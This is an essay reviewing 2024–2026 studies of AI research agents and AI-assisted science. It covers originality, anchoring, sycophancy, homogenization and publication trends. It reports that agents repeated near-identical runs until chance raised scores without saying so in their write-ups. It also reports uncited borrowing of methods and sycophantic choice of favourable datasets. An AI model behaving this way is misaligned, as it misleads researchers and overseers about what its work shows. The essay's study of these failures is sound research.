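Inherited leanings would matter less if agents readily found good methods that nobody had published. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested this for the research group Epoch AI. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new technique for post-training a language model, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

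They compared the results with a human-designed method from January 2026, described in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, that neither model had seen. A model learning to write code or solve mathematics problems by reinforcement learning usually receives only a score for each attempt. This method also uses written feedback, such as error messages, that explains why an attempt failed. The model then acts as its own teacher and learns from its mistakes in more detail.

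By a generous measure, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. With similar training times, it achieved only 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and neither write-up made this clear.

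Fable 5 fell short of the human result even when Owen and Bye gave it the text of the paper, so lack of originality was only part of the difficulty. Newer models, which had probably seen the paper in training, did not match its result either. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the published method. The test compared the agents with just one human method, and some published methods are probably much easier to rediscover than others.

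Astra did not mention the method it had borrowed from in its write-up, although it had searched the code for the method's name. Sol and Fable 5 barely acknowledged earlier work, even where their reasoning showed that they were relying on it. If automated researchers often write papers like this, their reference lists will understate how much they relied on human research, and early framings will be harder to trace through the literature.

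*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that no automatic score could settle. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differed from what it had been given before. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for a leading conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, one of the agents' papers received a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

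The agents did all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the human authors' own, which nobody had told them. This suggests that the choice of a research direction may often depend little on who makes it, because people and agents who know the same literature begin in much the same place. It does not show where they would begin if the literature were different.

The agents did much worse after that. They started with their most ambitious ideas, rejected them after small experiments that could not have settled whether they worked, and fell back on weaker ones. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Its AI reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agent responded mostly by adding caveats instead of reconsidering the design. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same problems.

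These agents gave up on promising ideas too soon, much like the medical researchers in Zollman's example, whereas arguments about entrenchment usually assume that agents will stick to the agenda they inherit. Giving up early could also entrench established approaches, since a new approach often needs several attempts before it works and established ones have already had them. The human graders had their own favoured approaches and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than other reviewers. But most of their criticisms were about weak evidence and unclear writing, and the AI reviewers raised many of the same points.

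AI systems have produced some original methods, including the weak-to-strong supervision method that Wen and colleagues called alien. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* reports that in January 2026 a system called TTT-Discover improved low-level code used in AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, by more than 15% over the best human version. The engineers who had set the task said its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries but better executed. AI has gone further in mathematics. The Decoder reported in *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes* that the model had disproved a conjecture that had stood for 30 years.

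In all three cases there was a quick or conclusive way to check whether an idea worked, so an AI system could try something unusual without relying on anyone's opinion of it. Kirgis and colleagues' questions had no such check. But a score is not enough by itself, since the agents in Epoch AI's test had one and still fell back on familiar methods. Each experiment was expensive and the results were noisy, so the agents may have had too few attempts to develop an unfamiliar idea.

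Both studies mainly tested models from mid-2026, and companies have released stronger ones since. Agents are also getting more opportunities to try their own ideas. In its November 2026 *Technical primer*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, though people still set the priorities.

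## Experiments on people and AI forming research ideas together

Many of the people who set priorities for automated research now develop their ideas in conversation with a language model. A researcher's half-formed hypothesis can influence what the model proposes, and those proposals can influence what the researcher pursues. Discussions of this influence often conflate three mechanisms with different causes. In anchoring, the model stays close to the idea it is given. In sycophancy, it favours whatever the researcher seems to believe. In homogenization, it gives many researchers similar suggestions, whether or not they have an opinion.

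### One mistaken hypothesis

Suppose a researcher working on weak-to-strong training believes that a weak teacher is almost always right when it is confident, and so expects that training the strong model on only the confident labels will remove most of the teacher's mistakes. But the teacher is often wrong when it is confident, and the method works on only three of the ten datasets that the field uses.

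The researcher asks an AI assistant to develop the idea. The assistant suggests trying several confidence thresholds, estimating confidence better and taking a vote among several teachers. These suggestions are reasonable, but they all rest on the assumption that confidence is the right thing to look at. This is anchoring, and it could happen even if the researcher had no opinion about the idea.

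The researcher then says the idea looks promising and asks for three datasets to test it on. A sycophantic assistant picks the three where the method is most likely to work, and it works on all of them. If the three had been picked at random, that would happen only 1 time in 120. The researcher assumes the assistant's picks are a fair sample and becomes much more confident, although the assistant has said nothing false.

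Suppose ten researchers have the same idea, and each asks for one dataset from an assistant that has no tendency to agree with them. If the assistant picks a dataset at random for each researcher, the chance that all ten see the method succeed is about six in a million. If it picks one at random and recommends it to everybody, the chance is 30%. This homogenization makes the ten results correlated, and the researchers could not prevent that by hiding their opinions from the assistant.

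### Staying close to the starting papers

In the largest study of anchoring, *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) gave AI agents sets of five related papers and asked for a new research idea. They combined five agent designs with five language models and collected 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, including pancreatic cancer treatment and offshore wind power. They measured how far each idea had moved from its five starting papers by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating the cosine distance between the idea and the average of the papers. This distance is 0 when two texts match and grows as they differ. For comparison, they used later human papers that cited at least one of the five.

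The AI ideas were an average distance of 0.322 from the starting papers, about a fifth less than the human papers' 0.410. The difference appeared in all 12 scientific fields, even though every design's instructions asked for originality. The design that asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before" reached 0.382, while a model that answered once, without searching for other papers, reached 0.265. GPT-5.4, probably the most capable of the five models, stayed closer to the starting papers than the four smaller ones did.

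The comparison probably exaggerates the effect. A human paper may cite one of the five starting papers for a minor point and be about something else, whereas the agents had to base their ideas on all five. Moving further from the starting papers also doesn't necessarily lead to a better direction. Tang and Yang found that the agents' ideas covered 28.5% of the following year's most common research topics, while the human papers covered 36.5%. But the design that moved furthest from its starting papers covered only 25.0%, less than the model that answered once and stayed closest (33.1%).

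This is evidence of anchoring on a set of papers, which is narrower than anchoring on a framing. A direct test would randomly assign agents of the same kind to read one of two descriptions of the same problem. Half might read that overseeing a more capable system means learning from flawed labels, and half that it means getting a model to reveal what it knows. If the two groups' proposals still differed after both had searched the same literature, the framing would have had its own effect.

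### Agreeing with the researcher

Sycophancy has been easier to study with a randomised experiment. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, recruited 557 people online to play a game based on a classic psychology task. Everyone saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three must be even. A chatbot built on GPT-5.1 then gave them two more examples, one at a time, and after each they stated their best guess and their confidence in it.

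Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned people to five versions of the chatbot. One showed even numbers from a fixed random list, and another kept the model's ordinary behaviour.

| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Show random examples that fit the true rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Show examples that contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
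| Praise the person's thinking | 11.8% | not given here |
| Show examples that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing examples | 5.9% | +5.4 |

*Results from Batista and Griffiths. All examples fitted the true rule, except possibly where the chatbot had no instructions on choosing them.*

People with the ordinary chatbot found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random examples, and they became more confident. People whose chatbot was instructed to confirm their guess had similar results. People did no worse with praise alone than with the ordinary chatbot, so the choice of examples probably did more harm than flattery did.

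A perfectly rational person could be misled in the same way. Suppose the true rule allows 100 sequences and someone's guess, "even numbers going up by two", allows ten of them. If the chatbot draws two examples at random from the 100, there is a 1% chance that both fit the guess, so the person will almost certainly discover the mistake. If it draws them from the ten, both will fit. Each fitting sequence is ten times as likely under the guess as under the true rule, so someone who starts with even odds and assumes that the examples are random will end up at 100 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that if people's initial guesses follow the evidence they have, and a chatbot then generates examples from each person's guess, the share of the population that holds each hypothesis stays the same on average while individuals grow more certain.

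The participants were members of the public who spent about five minutes on a puzzle. Researchers have more knowledge and more time, and they can run tests that the assistant did not choose. But people tend to look for confirming cases even without an assistant. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) recounts that in the original 1960 experiment, where people proposed their own sequences, only 6 of 29 got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 eventually did. It also describes a study in which language models took the person's role and could test up to 30 sequences to find a hidden rule. The best model succeeded 26% of the time. The rules differed, so the scores are not comparable, but a model that a researcher consults may also tend to look for confirming cases.

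AI agents can fail to revise a hypothesis even when there is no user to agree with. In a test of AI agents on chemistry research, described in Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*, the agents changed their output in response to contradictory evidence only 26% of the time. An assistant that sticks with a researcher's mistaken hypothesis may therefore be sticking with whatever hypothesis came first, rather than agreeing with the researcher.

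### Beliefs, instructions and conclusions

A model that can analyse real data has less freedom to choose agreeable examples. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much freedom remains. Two coding agents studied whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human teams had already studied with the same survey data. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 each carried out the whole analysis 20 times, from research design to written conclusion.

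The agents used a wide variety of methods. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run and Codex about 18, close to a typical human team's number. On most outcomes, the agents' estimates were similar to the human ones. By another measure, Codex was less varied than people. Two of its statistical models typically shared 70% of their analytic choices, compared with about 45% for two human models. Both agents also seldom used countries outside a narrow set. Half of Claude Code's runs used the 13 countries from the original published study, as did a quarter of the human teams. The agents may have defaulted to that study's choices because its data file was in their working folder.

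Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated the runs with a prompt that described the agent as a social scientist who believes immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average estimates barely changed. The number of runs supporting the hypothesis rose from two to five out of 20 for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, and chance could explain both increases. The prompt gave the belief to the agent rather than its user, so this is not quite a test of sycophancy, but it does show that a strong opinion in the prompt need not distort an analysis.

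An explicit instruction had a much larger effect on one agent. When the prompt asked for the results that best matched the hypothesis, 18 of Claude Code's 20 runs supported it, while Codex's total rose only to five. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the way it drew conclusions from them did change. In the ordinary runs, half of its conclusions quoted a rule set in advance, such as requiring four of six effects to be negative and statistically significant. With the new instruction, only two of the 20 did. Most of the runs had no explicit rule in their plans, and nearly all of those supported the hypothesis.

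Some of this is instruction-following, since the prompt asked for a selective answer. But Balani and Panda (2026), in *Reporting Under Pressure*, found that a request can change a model's conclusions without asking for a particular one. They paired each of four summaries of invented results with each of four requests and collected 30 responses to every pair, 480 in all. When the data showed a real effect, no response to the neutral request got the conclusion wrong, but 29 of the 30 responses to the request to be as critical as possible got it wrong, mostly by treating a sound result as suspect.

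When asked for the strongest positive case from a study too small to show anything, the model misjudged the result in all 30 responses. Most of them called it a convincing finding of no effect, which was neither supported by the evidence nor what the user seemed to want. In a third dataset, an apparent effect disappeared once the analysis accounted for response length. None of the 120 responses about that dataset got the conclusion wrong, whatever the request. Perhaps a specific failed check is harder to explain away than general uncertainty. Another AI model judged the responses, so the exact rates depend on its assessment of what the data supported.

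A researcher who asks for the best case for an agenda is in a similar position, except that evidence about an agenda seldom includes a decisive failed check. *PseudoBench* (2026) tested an extreme case by giving seven automated research systems 200 pseudoscientific claims, such as a design for a perpetual motion machine, and instructing them to write papers supporting the claims. The systems almost never refused. Their papers on physics, engineering and earth science kept closer to the original claim than those on mathematics or mysticism. The researchers suggest that mathematical claims are easy to check by calculation and mystical ones do not look like science, while claims in the other fields came with familiar formulas and were hard to refute quickly. A mistaken research framing is likely to have those last two features.

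### Similar suggestions for many researchers

The concern about homogenization became prominent after *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), a study with more than 100 researchers in natural language processing. They rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas, 5.64 to 4.84 on a ten-point scale. But the model soon began repeating ideas, and only about 200 of the 4,000 it generated on a topic were distinct.

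*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems for automated research, explains that novelty checks compare each idea with earlier papers, not with the other ideas the same model is producing. So if a model gave a thousand researchers the same original suggestion, every copy would pass as novel.

Tang and Yang's data give the best recent measure of this loss of variety. Within a research area, the average distance between two AI ideas was 0.554, compared with 0.599 between two human papers, a reduction of 7.5%. AI ideas were closer together in all of the 12 fields except mathematics. Ideas from two different language models were 0.570 apart, so switching models recovered only about a third of the lost variety. The reduction is much milder than the duplication in the 2024 study, partly because the agents began from many different sets of papers. Researchers who bring different starting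 points to an assistant may keep some of their variety, even though each stays anchored to one starting point.

A small pilot by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, came closer to real researchers' situation. They gave a version of Claude Haiku the biographies and publication titles of 24 AI researchers and asked for one research direction for each. Four of the 24 received a near-duplicate of someone else's, and all four directions concerned uncertainty in medical image analysis. The pilot did not measure how often researchers in the same subfield choose overlapping projects on their own, so some of the duplication may be ordinary. Xu and colleagues could reduce the overlap with more detailed profiles and a penalty for similarity.

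None of these comparisons randomly assigned researchers to work with or without AI. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment on creative writing in which access to AI improved each person's story but made the stories more alike. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes how such an effect could reinforce itself. Models favour common patterns in their training text, people adopt those patterns, and their writing becomes training text for later models.

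### What scientists thought of the suggestions

Whether AI suggestions influence research also depends on which ones people accept. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this. The researchers extracted the question behind each of 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, leaving out the authors' own hypotheses. They had 26 AI models propose hypotheses and sent each paper's authors five to rate. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings.

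The variety of hypotheses depended on the type of model. Nineteen of the models were older-style chat models such as GPT-4o, which answer without working through a problem first, and their hypotheses for a given paper were very similar. Reasoning models such as o3, which do work through a problem first, covered a wider range of ideas, though Bao and colleagues could not establish whether that range was wider or narrower than the scientists'. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and reasoning has since become standard, so the finding about chat models may not apply well to current assistants. However, Tang and Yang still found reduced variety with GPT-5.4.

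The reasoning models did not cluster as the chat models did, but both kinds rarely proposed null hypotheses, which state that something has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Bao and colleagues write in their summary that no model proposed these spontaneously, but their detailed results show only that every model did so less often than the scientists, who rarely did so themselves. The researchers attribute the models' lower rate to the scarcity of published null results in the training data.

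This gap could make bad framings harder to correct, because the claim that would show a framing is bad is often a null hypothesis, such as "A higher PGR on these datasets does not make human supervision more reliable." An assistant that seldom proposes null hypotheses would seldom suggest testing the assumption behind a research agenda.

Bao and colleagues found that scientists preferred hypotheses similar to their own. The scientists rated hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and their willingness to adopt them. When the first three ratings were equal, a 0.24 increase in similarity score raised willingness to adopt by about 0.3 points, as much as a one-point increase in rated probability did. Rated probability affected willingness to adopt about two and a half times as much as rated novelty. Scientists also rated similar hypotheses as more feasible and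 more likely to be true, but less novel.

Scientists may have good reasons for this, since they know their own approach and can judge it best. But if researchers accept the suggestions closest to what they already think, and developers train assistants on what researchers accept, the assistants will learn to anchor on researchers' existing ideas. Bao and colleagues trained a model on the ratings of novelty, feasibility and probability. It was much better than existing automated judges at predicting which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. They note that such a model captures current taste, which scientific communities keep revising. Resolution's founders plan to teach models the research taste of human experts, and would face the same difficulty.

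Bao and colleagues also looked for signs of these patterns in almost 39 million medicine and social science papers from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts with no null claim had been falling before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and rose afterwards, more sharply in medicine, where AI use is more common. The timing fits their explanation, but other things also changed after 2022. Scientists who use AI to polish an abstract might also lose a sentence about a null result without changing the research.

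### From ideas to research programmes

Nearly all of these experiments stop when someone has an idea or a conclusion. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) is an exception. Si and two colleagues randomly assigned 43 researchers ideas from either human experts or a language model, and each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Other experts then reviewed the finished projects. The AI ideas had scored higher as proposals, but their scores fell more than the human ideas' scores, and the advantage disappeared. Ratings of an untested idea are therefore a poor guide to its value, and most of the evidence on AI-assisted ideas consists of such ratings or of measures of similarity.

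Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 57 researchers rate ideas in two waves, including one idea that stayed the same, and found that their judgements shifted. Researchers might reject an idea today and like it a few months later, or the reverse, without any new evidence about it.

Even 100 hours covers only one project, and a research programme consists of many projects that build on each other. Suppose each new project starts from the last one and goes in a random direction. By Tang and Yang's averages, an AI-generated step has a similarity of 0.678 to its starting point, and a human step has 0.590. After four AI steps, the similarity to the original papers would be about 0.21, the same as after three human steps. Agents that worked ten times as fast as people would then move away from the original papers much sooner, despite taking shorter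 steps. But if each step tended to lead back to the same popular themes, the agents would not get far however many steps they took. Experiments that measure only one step cannot distinguish these cases.

The effects of sycophancy could also fade or build up over a long research programme. A researcher whose assistant chose three favourable datasets may learn of the mistake when somebody tries a fourth. But by then the researcher may have hired people to pursue the idea, built software around it and trained agents on the early results. To find out whether the effects more often fade or build up, experimenters would have to give research teams different starting hypotheses, some known to be wrong, and follow the teams through several rounds of results. They would also need to let the teams choose their own tests, because a test the experimenters impose could correct a mistake the teams would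 never have noticed.

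## Publication records since scientists began using AI

Publication records cover far longer periods than any experiment, and they show what whole fields worked on before and after scientists began using AI. But nobody assigned those scientists to use AI or not, so it is harder to tell what caused a change. The records also cover people who use AI as a tool, not automated researchers.

### Papers that use AI methods

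In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024; final version in *Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where many researchers develop AI methods instead of applying them. To find papers that used AI, they trained the language model BERT on titles and abstracts, using papers from AI journals and conferences as examples. BERT identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Experts labelled 1,320 papers to check its accuracy, and BERT scored 0.875 against their labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses.

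"Using AI" here means using an AI method that appears in the paper's title or abstract. The most common methods include support vector machines, principal component analysis and neural networks for images. A biologist who got an idea from a chatbot and never mentioned it would count as a non-user. Only 4.8 million of the papers, about 12%, date from 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns in these papers, but they call this result preliminary.

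Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the scientists who use AI and those who don't. One AI paper is enough to count as a user, so prolific scientists are more likely to be counted. If every paper had a 0.75% chance of using AI, a scientist with 50 papers would have a 31% chance of counting as a user, while a scientist with five would have a chance of under 4%. They also compared scientists who took up AI in the third year of their careers with scientists who had similar records until then but never used it. By the tenth year, the users were publishing 9.6% more papers a year and receiving 24% more citations. That is still an incentive to use AI, but a much weaker one than the larger gaps would be.

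### How the study measured breadth

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues converted each paper into a list of numbers, much as Tang and Yang did with research ideas, and treated its 768 numbers as coordinates. In each field the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, found the average position of each group, and calculated:

knowledge extent = distance from the average position to the farthest paper in the group

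Across 1,000 repeated draws, the median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and the difference appeared in all six fields and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. A single unusual paper can determine a group's extent, but the AI papers also had lower entropy, which means they were more bunched together overall.

Hao and colleagues measured a difference between two groups of papers, not a decline over time, although they describe the result as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study. AI papers make up less than 1% of the total, and if other scientists carried on as before, adding some narrower papers would leave the overall range about the same.

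Part of the difference may also come from the AI papers sharing a method. Abstracts that all mention neural networks are similar in that way even when their subjects differ. Measuring the extent of papers that share another technique, such as electron microscopy, would show how much of the 4.63% is particular to AI.

In the same study, scientists used AI more in topics where abstracts often mention data, which may help explain why AI papers bunch together. The correlation was 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since. AI use had almost no correlation with a topic's earlier citations or with its funding. If automated alignment researchers behave similarly, they will concentrate on problems that already have datasets and benchmarks, whether or not those problems matter most.

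Hao and colleagues also looked at whether papers that cite the same original paper cite each other. The share of pairs in which one paper cited the other was 22% lower when the original paper used AI. This suggests that many researchers took up the same result without building on each other's work, which would make duplicated effort more likely and shared mistakes harder to notice.

It is less clear that narrower research is worse. Across 252 subfields, breadth had almost no correlation with average citations or with a measure of how far papers displace earlier work. Hao and colleagues take this to mean that breadth does not hold a subfield back, but there is also no sign that it helps by either measure.

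Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026), in *When AI Meets Science*, found a similar concentration using a different way to identify AI use. They used a language model to read the abstracts of 227 million works from 1960 to 2024 and separate works that used AI as a research method from those that only discussed it. Research that used AI was confined to a few topics with close ties to computer science. Both teams used the OpenAlex database, so any errors in its coverage would affect both findings.

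### Computer science after 2017

Alignment research takes most of its methods from computer science. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) studied 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025, also from OpenAlex. They took the ten keywords that most distinguished each abstract from the others and counted how many papers shared each keyword each year. They measured the inequality of these counts with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 when a few keywords account for nearly all of the total.

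The Gini coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017 and then rose to 0.33 by 2025. For example, four keywords that appear in 10, 20, 30 and 40 papers have a coefficient of 0.25. If they appeared in 6, 17, 32 and 45 papers instead, it would be 0.33.

AI's share of computer science papers grew from 40% in 2017 to over 55% in 2025. The rise began in the year that researchers introduced the Transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, and ChatGPT appeared five years later. So for most of the period, computer scientists were converging because they were moving to an approach that worked, rather than because a chatbot gave them all the same suggestions.

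Lu and colleagues also labelled each researcher's main subfield in each year as AI, systems or theory. Of 918,862 changes of label since 1990, 54% ended in AI. This is weaker evidence of a pull toward AI than it may seem, because the other 46% could all have been researchers leaving AI, and somebody who alternated between AI and systems papers would be counted several times. Better evidence is that AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year of the study.

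### Whether breakthroughs use up variety

Lu and colleagues argue that this concentration will make the next breakthrough harder, because a new approach combines ideas that the dominant one has not absorbed, and a field that drops its alternatives has fewer such ideas to draw on. For decades, only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks. If everyone had abandoned them, nobody could have built AlexNet, the image-recognition system that revived interest in them in 2012.

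To test this, the researchers treated every noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun counts as active once it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years. It "dies" after missing that threshold for three years, and can later revive. The share of new nouns jumped after AlexNet and again after the Transformer, and declined after each jump. The number of active nouns rose toward a ceiling and then fell below it, further after the Transformer than after AlexNet. Lu and colleagues think another decline has started since 2022, but they consider the data too thin to claim this definitely. They report the same cycle in structural biology.

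Nouns are a rough stand-in for ideas. Computer scientists wrote about "attention" long before it became the name of the Transformer's central mechanism, so a count of new nouns would miss the new idea. An idea that survives under another name would count as one death and one birth, and names of products and datasets would count as ideas too. Using phrases of several nouns, which gave similar results, reduces the first problem but not the others. The difficulty is worse for research framings, because two papers could both be full of the words "reward", "model" and "human" but define the problem differently.

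The fitted curves are also weak evidence. Each has six adjustable parameters, and the AlexNet cycle, from 2012 to 2017, supplies about six annual counts, so its curve could fit many different histories.

The dates also don't suggest that breakthroughs are getting harder. The Transformer followed AlexNet by five years, and ChatGPT followed the Transformer by five. ChatGPT's model was itself a Transformer, so that breakthrough came from developing the dominant approach further, not from a neglected alternative. Two intervals are too few to refute the theory, and the harm from lost variety might appear only when the current approach stops improving. For now, the concentration is better documented than its supposed effect on later discoveries.

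Lu and colleagues also ran a simulation that may matter more for automated research. Some conferences now require authors who submit more papers to review more papers. In the simulation, five of 100 scientists submit about ten times as many papers as each of the others. The more closely each scientist's share of reviewing matches their share of submissions, the more the accepted papers cluster around the tastes of those five. The researchers chose settings in which a reviewer's taste counts far more than a paper's quality, so the result shows only that this could happen. AI agents that write most of a field's papers and also review them would be in the same position as the five scientists.

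### Little change since ChatGPT

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (November 2026). They used the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to check whether existing trends changed after 2022.

Topic diversity is the average Jensen–Shannon distance between papers from the same year, calculated over 100,000 random pairs. The distance is based on how often each paper uses each scientific term. It is 0 if two papers use the same terms in the same proportions and 1 if they have no terms in common. If two papers each used two terms equally often and shared one of them, the distance would be 0.71. Real papers share few terms, so the averages are close to 1 and the changes are small.

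| Discipline | Yearly change, 2015–2022 (thousandths) | Yearly change after 2022 (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −1.86 | −1.13 |
| Mathematics | −0.16 | +0.25 |
| Physics | −0.27 | −0.12 |
| Health sciences | −0.18 | −0.66 |
| Life sciences | −0.15 | −0.52 |

*Trends in topic diversity, from Bekkerman and colleagues. Negative numbers mean that papers became more alike.*

Diversity was practically flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily from 2015, the first year in the data, and if anything the decline slowed after 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute the decline to the field's convergence on deep learning. Lu and colleagues also found that computer science was narrowing well before researchers could ask chatbots for ideas.

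Much of the apparent sharp narrowing in health and life sciences after 2022 came from standard passages about licences, funding and data availability, which journals increasingly require. Removing 105 such phrases eliminated most of the narrowing. The remaining health sciences data still favoured faster narrowing by about 7 to 1, but that evidence disappeared when the researchers left out 2025. The life sciences data were inconclusive.

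The study has only three years of data after 2022, so it can rule out a large change more easily than a moderate one. Suppose that 5% of physics papers moved to one new topic, and that any two of them were then 0.90 apart instead of 0.98. Only one pair in 400 would consist of two such papers, so the average distance would fall by 0.0002. The physics data can rule out only shortfalls larger than about 0.0006 by 2025. Papers also take time to write and publish, so work on many of the 2023 papers began before their authors had used a chatbot.

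The contrast with Hao and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest, because the two studies made different comparisons. AI papers in physics could cover a narrower range than other physics papers while physics as a whole stayed as varied as before. But the studies conflict over what to expect next. If AI papers are narrower because scientists use AI where data are plentiful, fields should narrow as more of their papers use it, whereas if the difference comes mostly from shared methods and vocabulary, wider use might have little effect on the questions people study.

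### Grant applications

Papers appear years after someone chooses the project, so applications for funding may give an earlier signal. Qian, Wen and colleagues studied applications to the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, the two main US funders of academic science, in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (2026). According to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026), the team had 5,700 confidential applications and 131,000 public records of awards from 2021 to 2025. The confidential applications came from two large universities and included rejected ones, which researchers seldom see.

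Grant applicants' use of language models rose sharply from 2023, with most using them either very little or a lot. The more an application relied on a language model, the more it resembled projects the same agency had recently funded. *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding*, published in Kellogg Insight by the business school where the researchers work, reports that applications with heavier use were about 4 percentage points more likely to receive NIH funding. Those projects also produced about 5% more papers, but rarely highly cited ones.

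If these relationships are causal, early choices could persist through funding. Applicants use a model and sound more like past winners, reviewers reward the resemblance, and the newly funded proposals join those that later applicants resemble. This process follows the copying rule of the urn models, except that funders add some extra conformity.

Other explanations are possible. A language model that edits an application might make its wording more conventional without changing the project. Scientists with conventional projects may also find a model more useful, because it was trained on more text about their subject. In either case, the model would not have steered anyone toward more conventional research. The higher success rate could also reflect clearer writing.

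### Who supplies the research question

Messages between scientists and chatbots show more directly which of them proposes what. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists in a scheme that gives academics free access to ChatGPT. All three work for OpenAI, which runs the scheme. To protect privacy, they had a program classify the messages instead of reading them.

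Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT, but 68% of scientists also sent at least three messages about ideas, according to 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Scientists brought a specific question in about 35% of the messages about ideas, asked ChatGPT to refine an existing idea in about 36%, and asked it to propose the research question in about 23%. The remaining 6% fit none of these descriptions.

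People therefore supplied the starting point in about 71% of these messages, and anchoring and sycophancy matter most when people do this. ChatGPT had more influence at the earliest stage. Liao and colleagues found that scientists still exploring possible directions often asked ChatGPT what to investigate, while those developing a specific question usually supplied it themselves.

The number of messages is a poor measure of AI's influence, because one suggestion could determine a year's work while a hundred others could lead to nothing. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports that Liao considers it an open question how many AI-generated ideas end up in finished papers. The participants also chose to join the scheme, so they probably use AI more than most scientists do.

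Choosing which hypotheses to test may soon matter more than proposing them. In a Google survey of more than 600 scientists, described in *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), respondents reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If AI makes hypotheses plentiful, the people who choose which to test will have more influence over the direction of research, even if they propose none.

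### From correlation to cause

None of these records show whether AI changed what scientists study or whether scientists who already studied certain topics were more likely to use AI. The controlled experiments on research ideas make it plausible that AI had some effect, since agents produced similar ideas even without self-selected users. But the experiments cannot show how large the effect is in a whole field, where people reject most suggestions and talk to colleagues who use other tools.

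A scheme like OpenAI's could provide better evidence. 智东西 reports that the company planned to give free subscriptions to the first 50,000 eligible academics who applied from late November 2026. Applicants who just missed the limit would probably be much like those who just made it, since both groups wanted access. Researchers could compare the quality of the two groups' papers over the following years, and how similar the papers within each group were. Some unsuccessful applicants would pay for a subscription or use another chatbot, which would make any effect look smaller.

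Even clear evidence that AI changes the variety of research would not show whether early human choices persist. Scientists could all converge on a topic nobody had considered before, or spread out among many old ones. To trace an early choice, researchers would have to identify a particular framing and follow its share of the work over time.

### Counting papers in a small field

These studies offer only weak evidence about alignment research. In Bekkerman and colleagues' ranking of the most common terms in computer science papers, "interpretability" rose from outside the top 1,000 in 2015 to 172nd in 2025. Many researchers use the word in work unrelated to alignment, so its rise does not show how alignment researchers divided their efforts.

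The computer science results are relevant to automated alignment researchers because the literature they inherit developed in a field that was already converging on deep learning. This concentration may be reasonable, since the systems that need aligning are products of deep learning. But because of it, agents trained on recent papers will have read much less about other kinds of AI system and how to make them safe.

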